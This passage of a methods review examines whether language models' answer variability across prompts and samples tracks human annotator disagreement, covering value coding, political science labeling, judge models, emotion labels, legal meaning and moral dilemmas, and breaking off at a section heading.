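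A related mistake is to use the same labels to select items and to score them. *Beyond correlation* (2024) considers items on which two human labels differ. On a yes/no question, this selection guarantees that the two people agree 0% of the time, while any third label must match one of them. Even a model that answers at random would therefore appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other. To remove this advantage, one trio of annotators can choose the contested items and the other can score them.

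### Choosing exactly three values

In the interview study, every expert and every prompt had to choose exactly three of the ten values, so the labels were not independent. If five experts choose security, benevolence and achievement, and the sixth replaces achievement with self-direction, then achievement and self-direction each have a standard deviation of 0.37, and one difference of opinion has produced two contested values. Even when people choose at random, the labels for any two values have a correlation of −1/9, because choosing one leaves fewer places for the other. Ten values in one interview therefore provide less evidence than ten separate passages, and standard significance tables for rho don't apply because they assume independent items.

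Rho also treats the values as ten unrelated categories, although coders and models tend to confuse neighbours on the Schwartz circle. Suppose the experts in an interview split evenly between benevolence and universalism and agree about everything else. A model whose answers switch between conformity and tradition, which are next to those two values on the circle, gets a rho of −0.25, and so does a model whose answers switch between power and achievement, on the opposite side.

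Shuffling whole interviews deals with the first problem, since each set of labels still adds up to three after the shuffle. Researchers can deal with the second by counting swaps. For each pair of values, they record how often one expert has the first where another has the second, do the same for pairs of prompts, and compare the two lists to identify near misses. Asking for a separate rating of each value would remove the forced choice, but it would mean more work for the experts.

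### Pooling across interviews

Pooling interviews can produce a match that doesn't exist in any single interview. In this invented example, the experts and the model rank three values in opposite orders in each interview.

| | Expert spread | Prompt spread |
|---|---|---|
| Interview 1: security | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Interview 1: achievement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Interview 1: benevolence | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Interview 2: security | 0.40 | 0.50 |
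| Interview 2: achievement | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Interview 2: benevolence | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Rho is −1 within each interview but 0.54 across all six rows, because the second interview was harder for everyone. The pooled rho would help a team decide which interview needs a second coder, but would mislead them about which value to check.

Adding up labels before measuring the spread can hide disagreement. If one expert marks achievement only in the first interview and another marks it only in the second, their totals match even though they disagree about both interviews. Kostina and colleagues' corpus-wide comparison adds labels up in this way, so its spreads are a poor measure of disagreement about individual transcripts. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) simulate a similar case, in which men and women disagree in opposite directions about two online comments. Combining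 the ratings for the two comments removes the gender difference. They conclude that researchers should never aggregate annotations across comments.

### How many coders and items

Most published advice on the size of such studies addresses a different question, which is how many human ratings it takes to tell two models apart. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters. On every dataset, about 1,000 ratings in total were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that more items help when the goal is to find the majority answer, and more raters per item help when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and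 colleagues, 2026) found too few ratings per item even in datasets known for having many. Homan and colleagues also report that as many as 100 ratings per item can be the best use of a fixed budget.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that returns diminish after about 20 annotators per comment when tracing disagreement to particular groups of people. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. This seems to conflict with *Forest vs Tree* and the other simulations, but the 2024 study ranked whole systems, and disagreement about a single document largely averages out of a ranking.

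A pattern match falls somewhere between these cases. The table shows roughly how many independent items a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% level. It assumes a true correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.8 for the prompt spread and 0.5 for the spread among six experts.

| Experts per item | Reliability of their spread | Expected correlation | Items needed | Expert labels needed |
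|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 116 | 348 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 77 | 462 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 49 | 980 |

Using many passages with a few experts each is the cheaper way to find out whether a match exists. But three experts per passage are too few to show which passages are contested, so a team that wants to check the model's suggestions one by one needs panels of ten or more.

All of these counts treat the labels as independent, although the same experts usually code every item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this assumption using safety ratings of chatbot conversations. With 5,000 simulated ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who had rated what and 0.045 when they accounted for it. Kostina and colleagues calculated their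 confidence intervals by resampling only the interviews. The intervals are probably too narrow because they don't allow for a different six experts or another eight prompts.

### A protocol

A team that wants to test whether a model's answers vary where its experts disagree could proceed as follows.

1. Choose about 80 separate passages from as many interviews as possible, and have at least six experts code all of them independently. Ask for a graded rating of each value, and keep every expert's ratings from before any discussion.
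2. Give the model the experts' codebook and the same rating scale. Write about 20 paraphrases of the instructions, the number Liu used, and run each one ten times on every passage.
3. Write down the main analysis before looking at the results, including which measure of spread will count.
4. For each value, compare the model's average ratings with the experts'. Report the same score for random answers and for a list of the experts' usual favourites.
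5. Separate the prompt effect from sampling noise. Correlate the prompt effect with the expert spread across passages, one value at a time, and correct both for the average rating.
6. Repeat the correlation on the passages where at least one member of one trio found the value, using the other trio to measure disagreement. This shows whether the match survives without the easy cases.
7. Split the experts into trios in all ten ways, and compare the model's correlation with each trio to the correlation between trios.
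8. Shuffle the passages to test whether the match could be chance. For the confidence interval, resample passages, experts and prompts together.

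## Text-by-text tests in other annotation work

The interview study shows which values were in doubt within an interview. A team has to compare texts with one another to learn which ones need a second coder. The political scientists Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean compare 1,400 texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*.

### Fourteen political science tasks

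They took one yes/no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and drew 100 texts at random from each study's material. The three of them, all doctoral students at Harvard, then labelled every text independently, without training on the tasks or discussing hard cases. They wrote the codebooks from the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, and gave the models the same codebooks. The last column of the table follows from the agreement rates they report.

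| What the coders looked for | Alpha | Texts that split the coders, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.869 | 2 |
| Taxes | 0.745 | 10 |
| Fiscal policy | 0.734 | 18 |
| Finance | 0.639 | 21 |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.460 | 23 |
| Climate security | 0.431 | 19 |
| Gun control | 0.411 | 42 |
| Western dysfunction | 0.392 | 17 |
| Fund allocation | 0.382 | 22 |
| Commercial issues | 0.372 | 15 |
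| Art of rulership | 0.363 | 37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.266 | 54 |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.224 | 45 |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.022 | 70 |

Nakamura, Tan and Yean report results separately for the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4 and the seven below it. This split doesn't quite separate easy tasks from hard ones, because alpha drops when one label is rare. Coders disagreed on 42 texts in the gun control task, which is in the more reliable group, but on only 15 in the commercial issues task, which is in the less reliable group because few texts were about commercial issues.

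Identifying moral rhetoric is the closest of these tasks to coding values. Coders decided whether a sentence from a party manifesto appealed to concerns such as care, fairness or loyalty. One contested sentence compared a health system to a high-wire act from which families might fall.

### Sixty-four prompts per task

The prompt had six parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, the wording of the labels, a description of the study and its data, and a cue to reason step by step. Switching each part on or off gives 64 versions. Seven open-weight models labelled the texts with every version.

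The researchers measured prompt spread with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that two prompts picked at random give different answers. The table shows the average separately for texts on which the coders agreed and texts on which they disagreed.

| Model | More reliable tasks: coders agreed | More reliable tasks: coders split | Less reliable tasks: coders agreed | Less reliable tasks: coders split |
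|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 0.071 | 0.132 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 0.108 | 0.235 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.190 |

In the more reliable tasks, GPT-OSS, a small open model from OpenAI, gave different answers to two random prompts about 4% of the time when the coders agreed and 17% of the time when they disagreed. Six of the seven models show the same pattern in both groups of tasks, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance.

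The exception is Mistral 7B, the oldest of the seven. In the more reliable tasks, its answers varied more on texts the coders agreed on than any other model's did on disputed texts. A model that follows instructions poorly can be nearly tied between answers even on easy texts, so its instability doesn't indicate which texts are hard.

Sampling noise can't explain the pattern for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers separately ran one prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, Gemma gave more than one answer on only 0.9% of the texts that coders agreed on and 2.0% of those they disagreed on. For Qwen, the figures were 2.0% and 1.9%. Nearly all of the variation in these two models' answers across the 64 prompts must therefore come from the prompts. The result for GPT-OSS is less clear, because its answers changed on 11.2% of the texts that coders agreed on and 40.6% of the others. Unless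 the 64 prompts ran without random sampling, noise could account for a good part of its variation.

The 64 prompts are not paraphrases of each other, which is a bigger problem for the question of rewording. Half of them lack the classification rules and half lack the definition, whereas the coders always had both. Including the rules raised agreement with the coders by about three percentage points, more than any other part of the prompt did. Sixteen prompts contain both, and recalculating the spread over those 16 would come closer to testing rewording and would require no new labels.

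Easy texts probably widen the gap, as easy values probably did in the interview study. In four of the tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", so many of the texts that coders agreed on had nothing to do with the topic.

Pooling the tasks could also exaggerate the pattern, just as pooling interviews can. Of the 260 split texts in the less reliable group, 70 come from the emotive rhetoric task, so a model whose answers vary on parliamentary speeches in general would widen the gap. Comparing texts only within each task would remove this problem.

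### Disagreement between models

Nakamura, Tan and Yean also gave the full prompt to 13 models, adding six from OpenAI and Anthropic to the original seven, and calculated Gini impurity across models. In the more reliable tasks, it was 0.075 on texts that coders agreed on and 0.250 on texts they disagreed on. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 0.085 and 0.239. Both gaps are wider than any single model showed across its 64 prompts. Missing instructions can't be the cause, since every model received the same full prompt. Weak models may still have widened the gaps by getting hard texts wrong.

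The coders had designed the study and knew what it predicted, so checks with outsiders are important. Five experts with doctorates labelled texts from the tasks on climate security and fiscal policy. For each task, they saw the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same label 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The contrast would be smaller on ordinary texts than on these extremes, but the experts did disagree more often on the texts where the models agreed least.

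Another check used published codebooks and the original coders' labels. On a task about nostalgic rhetoric, disagreement between models rose from 0.163 when the original coders agreed to 0.304 when they didn't. On a task with three categories, it rose from 0.276 to 0.364, and the confidence interval for the difference just included zero. Both increases were about 40% smaller than those the researchers found using their own labels for the same tasks. The panels differed in size, so this comparison is rough, but the main results may somewhat overstate how much more models disagree when human coders do.

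The researchers then recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States and registered their predictions in advance. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one task, again the ten with the most and the ten with the least agreement between models. Gini impurity among the workers was 0.24 on the texts that models agreed on and 0.38 on the others. When the models' Gini impurity was 0.1 higher, the workers' was about 0.034 higher, and this figure hardly changed when the researchers compared texts only within the same task. Pooling texts across tasks therefore does not explain the match between models and workers, at least for disagreement between models.

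On these 20-text samples, the workers agreed less with the three coders than the models did. Their average alpha with the coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models.

The researchers tested six simple features of the text, including length, rare words, hedging and negation, as an easier way to find disputed passages. Only length clearly predicted disagreement among the coders, and none clearly predicted disagreement among the models. Whether a text is hard seems to depend on how it fits a particular rule. For example, some disputed parliamentary speeches contained routine thanks and praise, and the codebook did not make clear whether these counted as emotive.

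Running one prompt repeatedly was a weaker guide to where coders disagreed than comparing models. Only three of the seven open-weight models (GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B) were clearly more likely to give more than one answer in ten runs on texts that split the coders. If GPT-OSS's rates held across all 1,400 texts, this test would flag about 270. Coders had split on about 160 of those, or 59%, compared with 28% of all texts. But the test would miss about 235 of the 395 split texts.

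### A clearer codebook

If unclear rules cause some of the disagreement, better rules should reduce it among both people and models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean tested this on the task about an adversary's domestic politics, which used advice given to US presidents during Cold War crises. They wrote clearer definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and added guidance for mixed cases. When they labelled the same 100 texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

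Agreement with the coders also rose for most of the recent models, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. It fell for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which may have struggled with the longer instructions.

The coders had written the new rules and already knew the texts, so their improvement probably overstates how much the codebook would help other people. The crowd workers are a better test because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or new version. Gini impurity was 0.42 among the 10 workers with the old codebook and 0.29 among the 12 with the new one. The workers' agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance.

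Repeating the 64 prompts with the new codebook would be the most useful follow-up for testing whether people's and models' answers vary for the same reason. If vague rules caused both kinds of variation, the models' answers should vary less on the texts that the coders stopped disputing.

### Weaker results for chatbot ratings and emotions

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* looks less encouraging. Wang, Zhang and Choi used the probabilities a model assigned to the possible scores under a single prompt to measure the spread of its judgments, then correlated that with the spread of human ratings. For 961 comparisons of chatbot answers, the correlations for GPT-4o ranged from 0.19 to 0.27. Those for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.14 to 0.24 when it scored the answers, but were about zero when it judged which was better.

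Another test used 1,000 chatbot answers that people had rated for five qualities. The spread of GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the spread of the human ratings at 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but there was no correlation for complexity or verbosity. Another set of comparisons also showed no correlation, and the models' choices depended heavily on which answer came first.

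When GPT-4o had to explain its reasoning before scoring single answers, its average spread on the comparison data fell from 0.116 to 0.041, but the correlation between its spread and human disagreement fell only from 0.24 to 0.21. This is more evidence that overconfidence does not explain the weak match in the interview study.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, compared four models with people who had labelled Reddit comments with any of 28 emotions. They selected 2,000 comments with varying levels of human agreement and collected 40 answers per comment from each model, ten at each of four temperatures, all using one prompt. Entropy in the models' answers correlated with entropy in the human labels at only 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model trained on labels from the same collection reached 0.47, though its training data may have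 included some of the same comments.

Entropy is an awkward measure of disagreement because people and models could choose several emotions at once. If every annotator marks both joy and love, the entropy is one bit even though they agree completely. For GPT-5.4 mini, the correlation was 0.216 at temperature 0, where repeated answers should be nearly identical, and 0.209 at temperature 1. Much of the correlation may therefore come from comments that express several emotions, and little from variation between repeated answers. Inoshita and colleagues caution that random sampling and human disagreement are conceptually distinct.

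### Asking a model to predict disagreement

Ni and colleagues asked models directly what share of annotators would say yes. They tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, three questions about emotion, and preferences between chatbot answers. In 95% of comparisons, the predicted shares correlated better with human variance than ten sampled answers did. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlations were still low, from about 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.37 for hate speech.

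The researchers mainly asked whether reasoning helps, and found that step-by-step reasoning generally improved the predictions of ordinary chat models. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (DeepSeek-R1 and smaller relatives) usually did worse than chat models on the texts that divided people most. The researchers closely read a sample of replies where R1 and a DeepSeek chat model differed. In 85% of these cases, R1's reply was based on the assumption that people would all apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's reply took their different backgrounds into account.

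The test on divided texts does not show, however, whether the models could pick out disputed texts, because the researchers selected only texts on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. It does show that the models leaned too far to one side on these texts. Answering "50%" every time would miss the true share by at most 17 percentage points, but the average errors for each type of model were between 19 and 29 points. On random samples, where the models had to pick out the disputed texts themselves, the reasoning models were not clearly better or worse.

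### Ordinary meaning in law

Courts sometimes have to decide how an ordinary speaker would understand a word in a law or contract. One US federal judge asked chatbots what "landscaping" means in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios, each already judged by about 30 members of the public.

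They asked about each scenario in nine ways, for example by reversing the answer options, asking whether the person was *not* covered, or asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. The models gave the same verdict under all nine forms for only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

Part of this apparently extreme sensitivity to wording comes from models that always answer yes or always pick option A. Across the nine prompt forms, such a model produces five verdicts of "covered" and four of "not covered" for every scenario. A Llama model with one billion parameters split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. Its prompt spread was close to the maximum but almost the same everywhere, so the spread could not be used to identify the scenarios that divide people. GPT-4, now an old model, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine forms on 125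 scenarios.

Purushothama and colleagues compared how strongly each model leaned towards "covered" with the share of people who answered "covered". This tests how well the two match on average. The plain yes/no question worked best, with GPT-4's lean explaining 60% of the variation in people's answers and a 70-billion-parameter Llama's explaining 52%.

Some confident answers were still far from the public's. In one scenario, an insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water, and an artist's bathtub had leaked paint. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

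GPT-4's verdicts split five to four or six to three on 13 scenarios, and researchers could use the same data to check whether those scenarios also divided the public. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in the prompt, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's.

### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers report their results. In ten identical runs, GPT-OSS gave more than one answer on 41% of the texts that split the coders and 11% of the others. That sounds like a strong match, but it can also be expressed as a correlation:

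correlation = difference between the two rates × √[s(1 − s) ÷ u(1 − u)]

Here s is the share of all texts that split the coders, and u is the share on which the model's answers changed. With s at 0.28 and u at 0.20, the correlation is about 0.33. Qwen2.5 14B's rates were 6% and 1%, a sixfold difference, but the correlation is only about 0.15 because its answers rarely changed.

| Study | Source of the model's variation | Correlation with human disagreement |
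|---|---|---|
| Interview study | Eight configurations | 0.31 to 0.46 |
| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* | Ten identical runs | about 0 to 0.33, converted from rates |
| *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* | Probabilities under one prompt | −0.04 to 0.36 |
| Inoshita and colleagues | 40 sampled answers | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Ni and colleagues | Share the model predicts, without worked examples | 0.10 to 0.37 |

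These correlations come from different measures and data, so only their rough sizes can be compared. The results that looked encouraging as contrasts between groups are mostly about the same size as those that looked disappointing as correlations.

The source of a model's variation also matters. Nakamura, Tan and Yean used the same texts and human labels throughout, and found a clear match for six of seven models when they changed the instructions but for only three when they repeated one prompt. A likely reason is that random sampling changes an answer only when the model gives a second answer a reasonable probability. Changing the instructions can shift those probabilities, so it can also change answers on texts where the model was somewhat further from a tie. The studies of chatbot ratings and emotions did not vary the wording, so their weak correlations are limited evidence against a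 match across prompts.

With the same method, GPT-4o tracked disagreement about correctness (a correlation of 0.36) better than disagreement about verbosity (about zero). People may disagree about correctness because a particular claim is debatable, which a model can also detect from the text. Disagreement about verbosity may depend more on how long each person thinks an answer should be.

Ni and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained small models on thousands of human labels. These models' predictions correlated with human variance at 0.43 and 0.55 for hate speech, but at almost zero for preferences between chatbot answers. The text may contain few clues about where people disagree over chatbot answers.

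It is uncertain where value coding falls in this range. The pooled averages for the 64 prompts don't show a separate result for moral rhetoric, the most relevant task. That task had only 23 split texts, so a separate figure would be rough, but it would bear more directly on values than the results for taxes or smoking bans.

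## Reworded moral dilemmas and the model's own verdicts

Most of the tasks so far gave people and models a text and a rule for judging it. Moral dilemmas come with no such rule, and people often disagree about them even when they have the same facts. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas after reading the consequences of each action. They agreed almost perfectly about what would be good for the person described (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92) but only weakly about which action was right (0.32 to 0.36).

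A clearer text would not have removed that split. The human judgments in this section also come from annotators, survey respondents and Reddit users rather than trained ethicists, so they can only show whether models' verdicts vary with wording where ordinary people disagree.

### MoralChoice

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice. It has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Three annotators checked each low-ambiguity scenario, and the researchers dropped those that most found unclear. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios, used a language model to generate more like them, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases. Annotators didn't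 check these scenarios. The researchers expected people to disagree about them but didn't measure whether they do.

Each model answered every scenario in six forms. There were three ways of asking, each with the two actions in either order, and the models answered each form five or ten times. Scherrer and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy and inconsistency with a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that compares all six forms at once. The two fit together:

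entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within a form + divergence between forms

This equation splits entropy the way the law of total variance splits variance. The first term on the right is sampling noise, and the second is the effect of the question form.

Most models were more uncertain on the high-ambiguity scenarios, where their answers varied more across repeated samples, but their inconsistency across question forms was about the same on both sets. Some of the strongest models at the time were fairly certain even on the high-ambiguity set. GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 tended to prefer the same actions, and all four leaned strongly towards refusing to help the mother die.

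*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports the opposite on the same scenarios, with answers matching across question types much less often on the high-ambiguity set. The two findings may be compatible, because counting matching answers doesn't separate sampling noise from the effect of the question form, as the divergence does.

### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest test of reworded dilemmas in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each conflict, four models, all now well behind the best, blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict.

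Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in 11 ways:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Two viewpoint changes retold the story without the forum's jargon, once in the first person and once in the third.
- Six persuasion edits added a cue about blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all 100 kept the central conflict. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted a verdict as a flip when it differed from the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

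| Model | Original posts with differing verdicts in three runs | Flips that noise alone would cause (estimate) | Surface edits | Viewpoint changes | Persuasion edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
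| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise, because 7.5% falls within the 4–13% of posts on which models gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs. But those percentages count any post where at least one of three runs differed, while a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority. When three runs split two to one, only one of them departs from the majority. Noise alone should therefore produce flips at roughly a third to two-thirds of the rate in the first column, depending on how close the model is to an even split between verdicts. On that estimate, surface edits changed a few verdicts for every model except perhaps DeepSeek. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, which had a flip rate of 7.3%, compared with at most 2.6% expected from noise.

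The effect of viewpoint is far too large to be noise, but part of it may come from the instructions. In one place the paper describes the evaluation prompts as tailored to each format, and in another as identical. If the answer labels changed along with the narration, they may have caused some of the flips.

Changing the instructions but not the posts also had a large effect. On 100 original posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict, and 22.5% changed when the same instructions were moved to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, 55.0% changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these choices matter more than anything else they varied, but their sample exaggerates the difference. They selected the posts so that GPT-4.1 had given each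 of the four blame verdicts equally often. As a result, "The other party is at fault", by far the steadiest verdict, made up only about a quarter of verdicts in the sample, compared with 55.6% on the full set of original posts.

### What counts as an ambiguous case

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that instability is concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, but they identified those cases from the models' own behaviour, not from the votes of Reddit commenters. They ran each model 15 times on the original version of 200 posts and treated a post as ambiguous for that model if its verdicts varied. The finding is therefore not direct evidence that models' verdicts vary more where people disagree.

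They found that a model is more likely to change its verdict when a post is edited if its verdict also varies across repeated runs of the original post. This is useful to someone with no human labels, but it would hold even if every human reader agreed about the unstable posts. The correlations are also modest, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek when the run used as the reference for flips is excluded from the measure of uncertainty. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, which the body of the paper doesn't explain.

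The other evidence is that verdicts blaming no one or everyone flipped far more often than verdicts blaming one side. This ordering is plausible, but the exact rates are doubtful. The paper gives both 54.0% and 30.2% for verdicts of no fault, and its rates for the separate verdicts are too high to average out to the overall 12.4%. These, too, are the model's verdicts, so people may find a post perfectly clear even when the model blames no one.

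A better hint comes from models that write out their reasoning. When one such model went back to check its conclusion on a post, the others did so on the same post 85.2% of the time. The models agreed on 24.6% of the posts that prompted a lot of checking, compared with 81.7% of those that prompted little. Something about a post seems to make it hard for several models at once, and the same thing could divide people. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva plan to release information about the comments with their data, so anyone could test this by comparing each post's flip rate with how evenly its commenters split.

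### Self-driving cars and clear cases

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, compared dilemmas with cases that hardly anyone would dispute. In the dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group of people or another. In the clear cases, the car either kills a group or spares it. Oh and Demberg used 16 versions of the prompt, which varied features such as the labels ("Case 1" or "(A)"), the order of the options and the punctuation. Some versions also changed the wording.

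The largest model tested this way, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer under all 16 prompts on 12.6% of the dilemmas. It gave the right answer under all 16 prompts on 64.5% of the clear cases. Its average accuracy on the clear cases was 99% when the labels were "Case 1" and "Case 2" and 94% when they were letters. So the model could follow the instructions, but its answers were much less stable on the real dilemmas. Smaller models often struggled with both the clear cases and the dilemmas, and one nearly always chose "(B)" under one of the prompts.

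Oh and Demberg also built dilemmas in which the two groups differ in only one respect. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B failed to give the same answer under all three prompts (the original, a variant, and the same variant with letters as labels). The last column leaves out the variant that lists Case 2 before Case 1, because this odd order caused problems even in clear-cut dilemmas.

| How the two groups differ | Answers not all the same, seven variants | Without the odd format |
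|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% | 10% |
| More or fewer lives | 22% | 14% |
| Higher or lower social status | 45% | 40% |
| Fit or unfit | 59% | 56% |
| Young or old | 59% | 56% |
| Male or female | 70% | 67% |

Three coin tosses fail to match 75% of the time, so the model's answers about men and women were close to random. They were much steadier on saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, which people also tend to favour. Age was an exception, since people in the original public survey tended to favour the young, but the model's answers about age were as unstable as those about fitness. But an average tendency doesn't show how evenly people split on a given dilemma, so even this table can't replace a comparison with votes.

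### Comparisons with human votes

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' answers with the human votes on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, which had an average of 32 verdicts each. For each dilemma, they gave models the same prompt as many times as there were human verdicts, then measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. The gap was small where people agreed and grew as they disagreed more, reaching about 0.34 for GPT models on the most evenly split dilemmas.

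The growth alone is little evidence of whether the models' answers vary where people disagree, because a model that gave the majority's answer every time would show it too. The table compares such a model with one that matches the public perfectly, assuming 32 answers from each side.

| Share of people in the majority | Gap for a perfect match | Gap for a model that always gives the majority verdict |
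|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.45 |

On the closest dilemmas, the gap between models and people was 0.34. If people split evenly, that corresponds to a model that gives one answer 84% of the time. Russo and colleagues observed that models often settled on a single verdict in these cases, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. They could use the same data to check whether each model's answers split more evenly on the dilemmas that divided people. Because they repeated one prompt, this check would measure sampling noise, and testing the effect of rewording would require new runs.

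Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini retell each post without the forum's language, to keep models from recalling the original threads. The models therefore judged a different wording from the one the commenters had judged. This may account for some of the gap between models and commenters, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's viewpoint changes also removed the forum's language and flipped about a quarter of verdicts.

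Models and people differed more clearly in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. The ten values that models cited most often made up 81.6% of their mentions of values, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. People's verdicts may split because of considerations that the models rarely raise, and rewording a prompt is unlikely to make the models raise them.

The one direct comparison between unstable answers and close human preferences concerns the quality of arguments rather than moral dilemmas. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had two models from Google's Gemma 4 family choose the better of two arguments, with each pair shown in both orders. The 31-billion-parameter model changed its choice with the order in 16.6% of pairs when crowd workers had rated the two arguments about equally, and in 2.6% when they strongly preferred one. The smaller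 model's rate fell from 35.1% to 22.7%, so much of its instability was unrelated to how close the arguments were. Close ratings also don't necessarily mean that people disagreed, because two arguments can get equal ratings when everyone thinks both are good.

These studies show that at least some models' verdicts are less stable on dilemmas than on clear cases. None tests whether rewording changes verdicts most often on the dilemmas that divide people most evenly.

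### Training for steadier verdicts

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also found that training can change how steady a model's verdicts are. They trained the smaller Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the answers it picked as better argued. If the model's preference changed when the two answers swapped places, the pair counted as a tie.

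Reversing the two options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios before training and 6.6% after. Its moral judgment didn't improve with its consistency. On posts asking for advice, it accepted the user's framing of the situation more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). In 44.0% of conflicts, it sided with the narrator no matter which party told the story, compared with 45.3% before training. Its accuracy in picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When it judged other people's arguments, their order changed its choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

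Putting four chosen examples in the prompt had a similar effect without any training. Order flips fell to 2.1%, while the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

The scenarios were the same before and after training, so people presumably found them just as hard. A low flip rate doesn't mean that a dilemma is easy, particularly if the model's training rewarded decisive answers.

### Rewordings that change the moral question

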